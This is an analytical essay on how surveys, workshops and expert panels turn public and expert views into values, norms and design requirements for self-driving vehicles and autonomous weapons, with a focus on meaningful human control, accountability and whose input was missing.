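The Dutch Automated Vehicle Initiative organised the 2016 meeting. Connekt, the transport network that hosted it, describes the initiative as a partnership of government, researchers and companies, and reports four talks in its press release *Uitkomst DAVI-colloquia Ethics* (2016). Bart van Arem, a professor at Delft, contrasted a cute, comfortable self-driving vehicle with "a black killer car". Tom Alkim of Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch public works department, cited research suggesting up to 95% fewer accidents, but thought society would find it hard to accept new kinds of accident that no human had caused. Herman Wagter of Connekt introduced the idea of naughty software. The philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, who later helped to develop the tracking and tracing conditions, argued that the debate on military ethics held lessons for cars.

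The participants then split into two groups, one on ethics and one on naughty software. Connekt's advance programme allowed 45 minutes for discussion. Connekt summarised the outcome in one sentence, reporting that participants recognised that self-driving cars would drive in mixed traffic and wanted a balance between safety and efficiency, among other things. This summary names conflicting values but includes no norm for resolving the conflict.

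Seven months later, Connekt's press release *Results DAVI-colloquia Ethics* (2016) announced a much more definite result, that people should always keep control over the system's behaviour. It described this advice as "the outcome of a series of expert seminars", with experts from the car industry, infrastructure policy and management, law and insurance. For the experts' findings, it refers readers to a white paper that Rijkswaterstaat had commissioned from Delft University of Technology.

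The white paper, however, suggests that the advice went from the author to the participants rather than the other way round. In *Ethics and Self-driving Cars*, Santoni de Sio (2016) takes the idea of meaningful human control from the debate on autonomous weapons and presents it as a personal claim. He mentions the March meeting only in a footnote, where he thanks the professionals for their insights and says that some of the paper's ideas were presented and discussed there. The participants may well have agreed with the advice, but neither the white paper nor Connekt's accounts record a vote, an objection or a participant's comment on it.

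The press release's opening sentence is also stricter than the white paper. "People should always maintain control" seems to require somebody at the wheel, but Santoni de Sio argues that people can have meaningful control without directing every operation, as long as the vehicle, the road and the rules together respond to human reasons. Even a fully automated car could meet this condition in principle, though not easily with the technology and law of 2016.

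The white paper's values are safety, human responsibility, and individual rights to physical integrity, mobility and privacy. Its norms are more interesting:

- Automation should arrive gradually, starting with cars that people partly drive or supervise.
- Developers should test vehicles in special zones, as some Japanese cities do with robots, before using them everywhere.
- Whenever a driving system's reckless behaviour injures or kills somebody, some human must be morally and legally liable.
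- The vehicles should not make life worse for vulnerable road users.

The last norm could conflict with the aim of saving as many lives as possible. Suppose automated cars save 100 drivers and passengers a year but kill 10 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 90, but Santoni de Sio suggests that this may violate the pedestrians' rights and could lead people who now walk or cycle to travel by car instead.

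Few of the white paper's proposals are close to being design requirements, and the paper offers those only as examples. One is a light that signals to pedestrians that the car has detected them, which an inspector could easily check. Another is an automated mode that works only on well-maintained, well-mapped and well-marked motorways. This would still need a standard for "well-marked".

The recommendations do not cover naughty software, the subject of one of the two discussion groups. Santoni de Sio explains that a car that follows every rule rigidly will fit badly among human drivers, while a car that learns flexibly from them may also learn from reckless ones. But the white paper leaves the question open, so Rijkswaterstaat got no advice on whether the car may pass the parked vehicle.

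### A self-driving bus and 30 statements

The British project, Ethical Roads, asked the public about this directly. Reed, Houghton and colleagues (2023), in *Self-driving but guided by people*, hoped to take a first step towards an "ethical goal function", a mathematical description of how society expects a vehicle to behave. They wanted the people the vehicles affect to have a say in it.

All participants considered the same imaginary service, run by a company called AutoCityBus. Its driverless buses carry up to 12 passengers at no more than 25 mph, and a control centre can help if something goes wrong. The buses have passed a government safety certification, and passengers get a refund if their journey is more than five minutes late. The certification probably made participants more comfortable with the bus because it addressed one of their main worries in advance.

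The team recruited most survey respondents through Facebook and a few through LinkedIn, and offered a prize draw for shopping vouchers. The report's summary mentions more than 2,000 participants, but the analysis covers the 1,502 responses that remained after data cleaning. Reed and colleagues report no weighting to match the British population, unlike the Australian design survey. People who chose to answer a survey about self-driving buses may also have stronger views on them, for or against, than the general public.

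Respondents rated 30 statements from 0 (completely disagree) to 10 (completely agree). Many of the statements were already norms:

| The self-driving bus ... | Average agreement |
| --- | --- |
| may take more risks to make up for a delay | 3.39 |
| should put its own passengers first if a collision with another vehicle is unavoidable | 5.23 |
| should take emergency action to avoid a pedestrian, even if passengers might get hurt | 6.96 |
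| should break the rules of the road to avoid a collision | 7.32 |
| should not break the rules to avoid holding up traffic | 7.68 |
| must share its data with government investigators after a crash | 8.94 |

A few others were closer to requirements, such as an emergency stop button for passengers, and lights or markings to show that nobody is driving.

People can disagree sharply even when their average answer is near the middle. Highways News' *Citizens help shape the future of self-driving vehicles* reports that 17% strongly agreed that the bus should keep up with traffic even if this increases the risk to pedestrians, and 16% strongly disagreed.

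The British statement about holding up traffic used almost the same case as the Delft interviews, a cyclist riding at 14 mph on a road with double white lines. 41% completely agreed that the bus should stay behind the cyclist, whereas six of the Delft experts thought the car should overtake. However, the British statement mentioned only the rule and the traffic, while several of those six experts had been thinking about the cyclist's stress and impatient drivers.

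### How the weightings turned norms into values

To derive values from these answers, the team linked 28 of the statements to one or more of eight factors, with a weighting of +1 or −1 for each link. The factors were mobility, legality, trust, safety of passengers, safety of others, cost, fairness and urban design. Agreeing that the bus should take emergency action for a pedestrian, for example, counted for the safety of others and against the safety of passengers. The average for each factor, on a scale from −10 to +10, was meant to show how important people thought that factor was. The team lists all the weightings in the report but doesn't explain there how it chose them.

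Trust ranked highest, but partly because of how the team measured it. One statement was that the respondent would trust technology companies such as Google and Apple to produce safe buses. A person who considers trust essential, and therefore refuses to trust Google, would disagree and so lower the measured importance of trust. The Dutch drone survey had a similar flaw, because its respondents rated a drone's conduct rather than how much a value mattered to them.

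Legality scored surprisingly low. Respondents mostly agreed that the bus should not break the rules to keep traffic moving (7.68) and that it should break them to avoid a collision (7.32). The first answer counts for legality and the second against it, so they nearly cancel out, leaving a difference of 0.36. Respondents had expressed a fairly clear norm that the bus should obey the rules unless breaking them prevents a crash, but the result looks like indifference to the law.

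The order of the eight factors also partly reflects which statements the team happened to write. Someone who answered 5 to every statement would score +5 on a factor with only positive weightings and 0 on a factor with equal numbers of positive and negative ones.

### Fifteen people in London

The project also held two three-hour workshops in London. Twenty-four people accepted an invitation, and 15 attended: eight men and seven women. The project recruited them from the survey or through Facebook adverts and gave each a £50 voucher. Two facilitators led them through scenarios about risk, road safety and data, took notes, and then asked them to rank the eight factors.

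On average, participants ranked the safety of others first (2.93), followed by trust (3.00), legality (3.27) and the safety of passengers (3.33). These differences are so small that one participant could have changed the order. In the individual rankings, which Reed and colleagues publish, one person put legality last. If that person had put it first and kept everything else in the same order, legality would have moved from third to first in the group's ranking.

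Legality ranked high in the workshops and low in the survey, which Reed and colleagues call an "intriguing inconsistency". Much of the inconsistency disappears when the cases are considered separately. Both groups opposed breaking rules to save time, and none of the workshop scenarios required the bus to break a rule to avoid hitting somebody. But survey respondents tended to accept the bus driving through a red light to let an ambulance pass, while most participants in the second workshop thought it should stay within the law.

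From the survey and workshops, the team drew five "ethical red lines":

- Self-driving vehicles should make the roads safer than they are now.
- The law should set clear rules for how they operate.
- Saving time or money does not justify taking risks.
- They should protect all road users equally.
- Operators may share data with reasonable parties, such as insurers and the police, if they do so transparently and respect data protection law.

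Reed and colleagues describe the red lines as their own interpretation of where people broadly agreed. Agreement on equal protection was limited. One workshop participant wanted the bus to protect even "stupid people who are crossing the road", but another thought that anyone behaving illegally was "fair game" for an accident. A third wanted the bus to brake for a dog even if a moped following too closely might hit the bus from behind. Some participants also doubted that a bus could avoid all risk. One had recently been on a bus that escaped a blocked junction only because the driver edged out.

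The red line on data is weaker than the answers it was based on, because it turns a duty into a permission. Respondents had agreed, more strongly than with any other statement in the table, that operators must share crash data with government investigators to establish what happened and who was to blame. This comes close to Bovens's definition of accountability, since the operator has to provide information to a forum that can investigate it. One workshop participant wanted an independent body to receive the data from every collision, because operators and manufacturers "have a vested interest". Another saw no reason to involve the government when drivers usually just exchange details. Accountability was not among the eight factors, so the scores couldn't show how much people cared about it.

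An advisory panel of 12 experts from the public, private and academic sectors met three times to review the study design, the survey results and the draft report. Reed and colleagues don't record what the panel recommended or whether its advice changed anything.

The project did not produce a goal function, and the team concluded that on many topics people disagree too much for one. The team did propose a promising next step, a simulation in which people would watch the bus pull out into a gap in traffic and say whether it was safe. If one person accepted the gap, the next would see a smaller one. This could produce a minimum gap in seconds, which an engineer could use as a requirement. Somebody would still have to decide whether the bus should satisfy half of the public or nearly all of it.

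### Eleven experts in Delft

The third exercise returned to meaningful human control. Calvert and Zgonnikov (2025), in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles*, report on a workshop at Delft University of Technology with 11 invited experts from universities, applied research institutes, industry and government. (The acknowledgements date it to June 2025, which must be a mistake, because the journal received the paper in November 2024.)

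The workshop began with a presentation on meaningful human control and why it matters. Participants then discussed in small groups where such control is lacking, what their organisations could do about it, and which research and pilot projects might help. Suryana, whose dissertation Calvert and Zgonnikov supervised, was one of three people who helped set up the workshop and took notes. The notes were later turned into a summary.

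The paper lists eight problems, several of which concern cars that share the driving with a person. At level 2 on the industry's scale of automation, the driver must stay fully engaged, and at level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions but may need the driver to step in. Participants thought that many drivers overestimate their cars and sometimes don't know which mode they are in, partly because manufacturers exaggerate what the systems can do. Driving tests still concentrate on handling an ordinary car. Regulations don't match what the vehicles can do, and regulators interpret vague rules differently. Participants also expected new types of accident, such as rear-end collisions when a cautious, rule-abiding car surprises the human driver behind it. The remaining problems include too few backup systems, commercial pressure and unclear responsibility.

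They proposed three actions: learning communities of governments, manufacturers and researchers; continuous assessment of drivers; and continuous safety certification of vehicles. The workshop's results fit into a value hierarchy roughly like this:

| Level | Examples from the workshop |
| --- | --- |
| Values | Safety, accountability, trust |
| Norms | Drivers' skills must keep up with the technology; software updates must not compromise safety or human control |
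| Possible requirements | Regular check-ins or performance tests for drivers; certification that covers each software update that changes how the car behaves |

The requirements are incomplete because they don't set a threshold for meeting them. Participants acknowledged this gap for certification, which they said needs a lot of basic research into what counts as appropriate behaviour for a vehicle.

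Continuous assessment also fits poorly with the participants' own view that it is unrealistic, and potentially dangerous, to expect a level 3 driver to step in when necessary. If they are right, more frequent tests will mostly confirm that drivers can't do it. Better backup systems would address the problem more directly, but the paper mentions them among the problems and in its discussion, not among the three actions.

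Calvert and Zgonnikov report general consensus on every point and say the workshop did not set priorities. They don't explain how they established the consensus. The eleven people, working in small groups, may have agreed, or some may have stayed quiet, and a summary of notes would look much the same either way.

Participants also agreed that meaningful human control has an essential role in solving these problems. This is weak evidence for the concept, since the organisers had just presented it and asked where it was missing. According to the paper, one can recognise the problems without it. The workshop also does not independently confirm the advice of 2016. SWOV's *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* describes a Delft research project on the subject, which Rijkswaterstaat, Toyota and the lorry maker DAF had joined in the meantime. *Realising Meaningful Human Control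 Over Automated Driving Systems* (Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022) presented the resulting framework. Calvert co-wrote it, as did van Arem, who was the first speaker at the 2016 meeting.

### Tracing one recommendation back

In their discussion, Calvert and Zgonnikov recommend that the law specify who is liable, and that solutions supporting accountability and forward-looking responsibility receive equal attention. None of the three actions that participants proposed specifically addresses accountability, so this recommendation must come from elsewhere in the workshop or from the two researchers.

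The closest match is the problem of unclear responsibility. Participants discussed how hard it is to allocate responsibility when the system is in control but needs a human to intervene. They also pointed to a lack of legal guidance on how to hold drivers and manufacturers accountable for safety, but did not identify a forum to which these two actors would answer.

The same passage adds that naming someone as liable does not settle who is really responsible. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h asks its driver to take over four seconds before it hits a stationary lorry. Under a rule that whoever has control is liable, the driver would be liable for the last 110 metres, even if nobody could have regained control in time. The paper does not explicitly attribute this point to participants. The emphasis on forward-looking responsibility could equally have come from Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's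 article on responsibility gaps, which Calvert and Zgonnikov cite.

The paper doesn't quote any participant on accountability, or report how many people raised it or which organisations they worked for. Calvert and Zgonnikov offer the raw data on request, and the notes may show whether a regulator or someone from a car company asked for clearer rules. The source of the request matters because such rules could decide whether the manufacturer or the driver is held responsible for a crash.

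## How the answers became norms

In most of these studies, participants filled in only one or two layers of a value hierarchy. Researchers or existing rules sometimes supplied the rest, and sometimes nobody did.

| Study | What participants supplied | Who supplied the rest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch drone survey | Top: scores for one strike on nine values | Researchers chose the values; Verdiesen wrote the accountability hierarchy |
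| Australian cadet survey | Top: importance of listed benefits and risks | Nobody |
| Estonian focus groups | Middle: norms, such as the commander's responsibility for unlawful killings | Nobody |
| Dutch expert panels | Top: eight values from a list of 16 | Existing military rules supplied the later drone model's norms |
| Australian Group Decision Room | All three layers, in outline | Researchers chose which features went into the survey |
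| Australian design survey | Bottom: choices among features, with reasons | Researchers linked the features to values |
| Ethical Delphi and Israeli interviews | Top: values and arguments | The city of Tel Aviv supplied one norm, its scooter rule |
| Delft interviews | Top and middle: reasons, predictions and a ranking | Researchers wrote the guidelines |
| British survey and workshops | Middle: agreement with 30 statements | The team wrote the statements, calculated the values and drew the red lines |
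| Dutch seminar of 2016 | Nothing on record | Santoni de Sio, in a white paper |
| Later Delft workshop | Middle, and some of the bottom: problems and three actions | Nobody set thresholds |

Only the people in the Group Decision Room worked on every layer themselves. In several of the other studies, someone else used their own judgement to fill in the layers that the participants' answers didn't cover. Van de Poel counts codes of conduct, laws and a technology's expected effects as sources of values alongside stakeholders, so a drone model can reasonably take its norms from military rules. But whoever fills in the remaining layers needs to argue for their choices, because the fact that people hold a value doesn't show that designers ought to follow a particular norm.

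### From opinion to norm

Even if everyone in the British survey had agreed that the self-driving bus should stay behind a slow cyclist, it would not follow that engineers ought to program the bus that way, because the result would only describe what people think. That conclusion needs a second premise, such as "a bus on public roads should follow the rules that most road users accept". Another survey could show that most people accept this premise too, but that result would also only describe what people think.

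Ethicists of technology call leaving out the second premise the naturalistic fallacy. *Ethics and Values in Design*, a review of the field, describes it as treating a value as justified just because people hold it. According to *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design*, methods built on stakeholder input therefore make it hard to tell defensible values from mere preferences. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* gives the example of authors who list morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. It proposes that moral values are those that override others, while things like cost and user satisfaction count only as factors in a trade-off. This definition is sensible, but it is a poor way to separate values from preferences, because stakeholders who disagree about a design often disagree about which value should override the other.

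*Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* (Jacobs, 2020) proposes taking the missing premise from moral theory. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that everyone should have, including bodily health, meaningful relationships and control over one's environment. A design may be unjust if it leaves some of its intended users below a minimum level of any of these capabilities. Jacobs's example is a town hall whose entrance has two steps and a raised doorsill, which shut out people in wheelchairs. The entrance could still be unjust even if 95% of visitors surveyed were happy with it.

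Critics reply that a philosopher has no authority to decide what everyone needs. Jacobs answers with a strategy from the capability scholar Claassen, in which the philosopher learns what people value and may revise the theory, but keeps the final say. Wolff and de-Shalit did something similar when they used Nussbaum's list for in-depth interviews and then changed it. This approach works better for automated vehicles than for weapons. Nussbaum's list includes bodily integrity and a life of normal length, which any weapon threatens, so a weapon designer would also need a theory of when killing is permissible. Jacobs developed the approach for health technology and does not offer such a theory.

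The first of two better reasons to give people's answers some weight is that those affected know what a value means in their own setting. Jacobs relies on this too, since Nussbaum kept her list abstract so that citizens could fill in the details. An engineer who knows that cyclists should feel safe may not know that a wet road makes a passing car much more unpleasant. But cyclists' knowledge of what safety means on a bicycle does not establish how much of other people's time that safety is worth.

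The other reason is that a fair procedure can make a norm legitimate. Cenci and Cawthorne (2020), in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*, argue for this with the case of a cargo drone that carried medical supplies and blood samples between the city of Pucallpa and a remote village in the Peruvian Amazon. They imagine that 80% of the local people make their living from the boats the drone would replace. The drone could then be unacceptable even if it were cheap and good for patients, and the villagers might prefer roads and bridges anyway. Following the economist Amartya Sen, Cenci and Cawthorne conclude that as many affected people as possible should choose the values through open debate, in a transparent and inclusive procedure, instead of designers taking them from a universal list.

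This supplies the missing premise, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. That premise is itself moral, so the procedure still needs moral theory. A fair procedure can also produce an unfair result. If the villagers agreed after a full debate that the drone should skip one unpopular family's farm, Nussbaum's minimum would be a good reason to overrule them. Cenci and Cawthorne's drone case illustrates their argument but does not test whether deliberation leads to better norms.

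Inviting every interest group also takes a lot of work, according to the Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, which reports on an attempt to put a set of digital values into practice. It suggests that a smaller group could instead properly record how it got from values to requirements, perhaps in an online document that others can add to. The record lets the group account for its decisions, though by Bovens's definition somebody must also be able to question the group about them.

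The two reasons require different evidence. If people's answers count because of what they know, one cyclist's explanation can be more useful than a thousand ratings. If they count because the procedure was fair, then who was invited, whether they heard each other's arguments and how the organisers combined their votes matter more. Most of the surveys provide numbers with little explanation and no debate, so they support norms rather weakly whichever reason applies.

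### What the list leaves out

Researchers also influence which values people name. As Cociancig and Heuer recount, value sensitive design has a standard list of 13 values, from privacy and informed consent to courtesy and calmness. The list includes accountability but not human dignity. Friedman and a co-author admit that it is incomplete and offer it only as a starting point.

The Dutch studies show how much the list of values offered to participants can affect the results. The expert panels selected accountability, which the drone survey had not offered, so a reader who saw only the two results might conclude that accountability had become more important.

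### An experiment with three moral theories

Without a list, the wording of the question has more influence. The Vienna experiment reported in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* tested this with 71 master's students in information systems. In the first semester, 24 of them analysed a smart teddy bear and 12 an app for bike couriers, both fictitious. In the second, 35 students worked in pairs on a real telemedicine platform. All had about six hours of teaching on three moral theories, then applied them one after another:

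| Theory | Question, in short | Ideas about values | Most common kind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences | What are all the thinkable consequences for the people affected? | 583 | Values that are a means to something else, such as efficiency (47.3%) |
| Virtue ethics, which is about good character | What would the technology do to people's character? | 386 | Virtues, such as patience (66.3%) |
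| Deontology, which is about duty | Which of the maxims you would want as universal laws does it foster or harm? | 295 | Values that are good in themselves, such as equality (56.9%) |

Two coders sorted these ideas into 113 values and virtues. The three questions produced similar numbers of values (78, 79 and 74), but the sets differed. The question about character produced 44 of the 47 virtues. In the telemedicine case, students named dignity frequently only when they thought about duties. A question about duties might also have led the Dutch panels to raise human dignity, which they did not select when they compared what a weapon might do next.

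The wording of the questions partly explains the differences. A question about character naturally produces virtues, and a request for "all the thinkable consequences" encourages a longer list than a question about one's own maxims. Students also always took the theories in the same order, so by the third they may have been tired or have run out of obvious ideas. Two pilot studies make this a less likely explanation for the totals. In one, the question about duty came second and still produced the fewest ideas. In the other, different people used different theories, and the totals ranked in the same order as in the main study. The experiment did not include a plain question about what matters, so it can't show that using a moral theory is better than using none.

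All three theories also had some of the same gaps. About half of the ideas concerned individuals' own well-being, and only about a tenth concerned society. The manuscript describes environmental values as almost absent, although its appendix shows that a quarter of the students working on the teddy bear and the courier app named environmental protection.

The researchers also compared the students' values with 11 themes that recur in 84 sets of AI guidelines. They found every theme for every product, except sustainability for the telemedicine platform and transparency for the teddy bear. In the guidelines, the theme of responsibility includes accountability and liability, but the researchers matched it with the students' values "responsibility & reliability" and "reliability & robustness". Someone can be reliable without having to explain their actions to anyone, so the students may hardly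 have thought about accountability, even though the researchers counted the theme as covered.

### How a formula can pick the norm

After participants rank several norms, someone has to combine the rankings. Suppose 12 people consider three norms for an autonomous weapon: outsiders must be able to review every strike, one named person must answer for the weapon, and a human must approve every strike.

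| Ranking, best first | People |
| --- | --- |
| Review, named person, approval | 7 |
| Named person, approval, review | 5 |

Review wins a majority vote by seven to five. The Dutch panels used a Borda count, which gives one point for first place, two for second and three for last, and the lowest score wins. Under this method, review scores 7 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 22, the named person 7 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 19, and approval 31, so the named person becomes the norm. Approval was nobody's first choice, but if the researchers had left it off the list, review would have won with 17 points to the named person's 19.

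The majority vote picks the norm that most people like best, while the Borda count favours one that few people rank last. Neither method is wrong, but researchers who choose between them take a position on whether it is fair for seven people's first choice to prevail over five people's strong objection.

Jacobs reports van de Poel's deeper worry that values without a common unit cannot be added up. Cenci and Cawthorne would avoid adding values up by holding small face-to-face workshops, from which they expect shared values to emerge "naturally". But talking until everyone agrees is also a way of combining opinions. The most stubborn person may win, and without a record of the discussion, nobody outside the room can tell whether that happened.

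### Two rival norms for accountability

The following branch of a value hierarchy is a constructed example. It concerns an armed autonomous weapon that protects soldiers on a road. The value is accountability in Bovens's sense, and the forum is an inspectorate outside the chain of command, which can question anyone involved and refer a case to a prosecutor. Two norms could specify the value:

| | Make every strike reviewable | Name one answerable person beforehand |
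| --- | --- | --- |
| Norm | After a strike, the inspectorate must be able to reconstruct what happened and question everyone whose decisions contributed to it | No weapon may take off until one person has accepted the duty to explain its strikes to the inspectorate |
| Design requirements | The weapon records its images, its software version and a separate identification score for each person | The launch software stays locked until an officer signs for a specific area and period |
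| | It transmits the record before it fires | The officer has passed a test on this weapon's limits in the past 12 months |
| | Nobody in the unit can alter or delete the record | The officer can cancel the mission before launch |
| | The inspectorate receives it within 72 hours | At a change of shift, the next officer signs before the first one leaves |

The 72 hours and 12 months are arbitrary, and someone would have to defend them. The other requirements can be justified by their purpose. For example, the weapon records its software version so that the inspectorate can trace an error to an update.

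Neither norm is sufficient alone, because a perfect record does not oblige anyone in particular to explain it, and an officer without a record may be able to say little more than that the weapon malfunctioned. An army could adopt both norms, and probably should, but they can still conflict. Suppose the manufacturer installs a faulty update the night before a mission, and the weapon kills a farmer. Under the first norm, the inspectorate finds the update in the record and questions the manufacturer. Under the second, it first questions an officer who could not have known about the fault. That officer may be accountable without being to blame, but an army that wants to close the case quickly could easily confuse the two.

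Existing answers don't settle the choice between the two norms. The Estonians who named the commander were closer to the second, and the Australians who paid for video recordings were perhaps closer to the first. Many people would sensibly answer "both" if researchers simply asked which norm they prefer.

A better task would ask participants to approve or refuse two launch requests and give their reasons. In the first, a trained officer has signed, but jamming will stop the weapon from transmitting its record. In the second, the weapon will record and transmit everything, but three allied units share command and nobody will sign for the whole mission. Someone who approves only the first request values a named person more than the record, and someone who approves only the second values the record more. The participants should include officers who would have to sign and investigators who would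 have to use the record. They could decide again after reading each other's reasons.

Part of the disagreement is factual, and researchers could test it with a mock inquiry. They could give the case of the farmer to several teams of investigators, some with the full record but no named officer, and others with the officer but no record. If the teams with the record found the faulty update far more often, that would be a strong argument for the first norm. The result would not show whether it is fair to hold an officer accountable for someone else's update. Asking more people about fairness can collect reasons and show who would accept which arrangement, but somebody still has to argue for what is fair. The researchers should then show participants the finished norm and ask whether it is what they meant.

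### Starting from conflicts

Two proposals from 2025 would make conflicts like these a regular part of design. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, define a conflict as a situation in which, given what an agent believes, none of its options clearly serves its goals better than the others. Their method of elicitation has five steps:

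1. Developers make cautious first assumptions about what stakeholders value.
2. They build a simple model of the vehicle and the people around it, each with goals, beliefs and possible actions.
3. Software searches the model for situations in which a conflict can occur.
4. Developers discuss these situations with stakeholders, for example by showing them simulations.
5. They correct the model and the assumptions, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until the result reflects stakeholders' expectations well enough.

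In their example, a car overtakes a cyclist legally but too closely for comfort. Developers would show cyclists the scene in different light and on different road surfaces, and might learn that splashing water, noise or obstruction bothers them. They could then add sensors that recognise a cyclist's discomfort, forbid close overtaking or give less weight to travel time. Asking cyclists is better than telling experts what the cyclist wants, as the Delft questionnaire did. It also comes close to producing a requirement, such as a larger passing distance on wet roads.

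But the software can find only conflicts between goals that somebody put into the model. If no developer thinks of a blind pedestrian who listens for engines, the search will not produce a scene with a silent car. Rakow and colleagues partly address this by letting road users report problems once the vehicles are in service. They point out that developers might not be able to explain a cyclist's complaint from logged distance and speed alone, so they may have to start recording road conditions too.

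They also propose to define where a car may settle value conflicts by itself. On a motorway, for example, it could weigh emissions, travel time and smooth traffic against each other, but it would have to ask the driver once it was 85% confident that the trip would take over 20% longer than planned. An inspector could check such numbers. The driver alone sets the 20% limit, though emissions and traffic jams affect other people.

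Rakow and colleagues report no trial with stakeholders, and they leave open how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. One pattern they suggest puts the environment above efficiency for more than half of the distance. On a 100-kilometre trip, a car could meet that target on 51 kilometres where saving energy doesn't slow it down, and ignore the environment on the other 49.

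The second proposal is about ranking values that clash. Pfister, Vierhauser and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Value-Complemented Framework for Enabling Human Monitoring in Cyber-Physical Systems*, deal with systems that monitor people near robots, vehicles or drones. Their framework has seven steps:

1. Identify the people affected and describe a typical member of each group.
2. Specify what the system will monitor, and whom.
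3. Identify each group's values.
4. Find design decisions that would serve these values, and mark which ones clash.
5. Resolve the clashes by prioritising the values.
6. Write detailed requirements.
7. Repeat the process until everyone affected agrees.

Pfister and colleagues tried the framework on a factory where a system warns workers who enter an area with robots. They wrote the workers' and managers' values themselves. The imagined worker wants to be able to withdraw consent to monitoring, which leads to an opt-out. The imagined manager wants to hold employees accountable for accidents they cause, which leads to tracking who enters dangerous areas. In the end, though, the system always warns people who enter, so workers cannot opt out.

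The example does not show how to reach that result, because the fifth step has no method yet. Pfister and colleagues point to criteria in the engineering standard IEEE 7000 and leave the rest to future work. They also don't say what should happen if the people affected never agree, which is when a method for prioritising would be most useful.

They justify the lack of an opt-out on safety grounds, but safety requires less monitoring than the manager wants. A badge could sound an alarm near a robot, and call for help if the worker did not move away, without recording who had been there. Names are needed only because the manager wants to hold employees accountable. A record with names would make factory workers answer to their boss, whereas in the weapons example it makes officers answer to an outside inspectorate. Designers should therefore write down who answers to whom before they decide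 whether accountability outweighs privacy.

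## Whose input was missing

People who live where an army might use an autonomous weapon have no way to complain to its designers, whereas factory workers can at least complain to the manager who monitors them. Researchers did not seek out these residents for any of the weapons studies. The table compares each study's sample with the people its subject could affect.

| Study | Who answered | Affected people the researchers did not seek out |
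| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch drone survey | Defence staff, and online workers mostly in the United States | People in Iraq, where the story takes place |
| Australian cadet survey | Trainee officers | Civilians; experienced commanders |
| Estonian focus groups and interviews | Residents and soldiers | People outside Estonia |
| Japanese survey | Civilians | Residents of a war zone like "Country B" |
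| Dutch expert panels | Experts on autonomous weapons | People living near the road in the scenario |
| Australian Group Decision Room | Specialists | Serving members of the Australian armed forces |
| Australian design survey | Members of an online panel | People abroad who might live near a bombing |
| Ethical Delphi and Israeli interviews | Professionals | Lay road users |
| Delft interviews | Experts | Cyclists and passengers |
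| British survey and workshops | Members of the public | People who use neither Facebook nor LinkedIn |
| Dutch seminar and later Delft workshop | Professionals and researchers | Lay road users |

Some of these absences are less complete than they look. On the Dutch panels, for instance, five panellists had seen war or been in a conflict zone, and at least two of them were civilians, because only three panellists were military. But those civilians may have been veterans, aid workers or visiting researchers rather than people who had lived under armed drones.

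The clearest gap is that no study set out to recruit people whom a weapon had wrongly targeted, or their relatives. They could tell designers things that experts would have to guess, such as which farm tools look like rifles from above and when people carry them to the fields. Interviewing them is much harder than emailing colleagues, and it could distress them or put them in danger. Researchers could start with existing testimony, or work through organisations that already support survivors.

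The soldiers who answered all came from the Netherlands, Australia and Estonia, which are wealthy countries. Armies with recent experience of autonomous weapons are missing. Verdiesen mentions that Ukraine uses an autonomous drone, the DroneHunter F700, to protect its energy facilities from Russian attacks. The drone's operators probably know more than an Australian cadet about what happens when it makes an error.

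In the driving studies, the problem is instead that an average can hide the views of small groups. Pedestrians and cyclists surely answered the British survey, since almost everyone walks and many people cycle, and its 1,502 respondents probably included some disabled people and crash survivors. Average agreement that the bus should take emergency action for a pedestrian was 6.96 out of 10. Suppose 5% of respondents, about 75 people, had survived being hit by a vehicle and all answered 10. If everyone else averaged 6.80, the overall average would be 6.96, so the survivors would have raised it by only 0.16 despite having an unusually good reason for their view.

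A wheelchair user who can't jump back onto the kerb may need the bus to brake earlier than other pedestrians do. To find out, researchers have to recruit enough wheelchair users that their answers can be reported separately, and ask them why they answered as they did.

### Would lay people have added anything?

Verdiesen and Dignum considered adding sessions with lay people but decided against it because these "will not provide additional qualitative data". They based this on the information power of their sample, which depends on how narrow the study's aim is, how specific the participants' knowledge is, how much established theory supports the study, how good the discussion is, and how the researchers analyse it. They judged their small panels strong on all five.

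However, they concede in their limitations section that non-experts might well rank the options differently and select different values. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because a value that only lay people select is additional qualitative data, at least in a study meant to find out which values matter.

The argument works for technical questions, such as how facial recognition fails at 300 metres. But the people who use a road know best what they stand to lose when an armed drone patrols it, so the panels had little information power on that question, however expert they were.

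Lay people can also follow the procedure. Verdiesen and Dignum say they chose value deliberation partly because its developers had tested it at a large citizens' summit in Rotterdam in 2017.

Participants in the Australian design survey explained their choices, so their answers give a rough test of whether lay people add anything to what experts say. Some mentioned national self-sufficiency, and others wanted help during bushfires. Neither concern is among the 16 values that the Dutch panels chose from, or the ten or so that panellists said were missing. Other concerns overlapped. For example, Australians who wanted recordings as evidence of war crimes had much the same concern as panellists who selected accountability.

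This is enough to reject the general claim that lay people contribute nothing new, but it is weaker evidence about the Dutch scenario. The Australians were designing different machines, and the researchers had already put local components and emergency communication on the menu. The people who thought of bushfires may also have misunderstood what the system on a bomb-dropping drone was for. Experts would probably not have made that mistake. (They disagreed about what 99% confidence meant, though, so expertise in one field didn't protect them from confusion in another.)

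A simple, direct test would be to give the first Dutch questionnaire to lay people, including some from places hit by drone attacks, and count the reasons and values that no expert had mentioned. If there were hardly any, Verdiesen and Dignum would have been right.

### Feedback without the public

People left out at the start might still give input after something goes wrong. Verdiesen's feedback loop uses the findings of an investigation to prepare the next deployment. It follows a framework, based on World Bank practice, that covers the purpose of the feedback, the people involved, the process, the tools and the environment.

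Under "environment", Verdiesen wants the committees that review a weapon to include a wide variety of participants, including "non-obvious or vulnerable stakeholders". The examples are representatives of non-governmental organisations, industry and citizen advocacy groups. Industry is an odd example, since the manufacturer is neither vulnerable nor easy to overlook.

Under "people", Verdiesen considers five kinds of accountability, taken from Bovens:

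| Kind | Forum |
| --- | --- |
| Political | Elected politicians |
| Legal | Courts |
| Administrative | Audit offices and ombudsmen |
| Professional | Professional supervisory bodies |
| Social | Interest groups, non-governmental organisations and the public |

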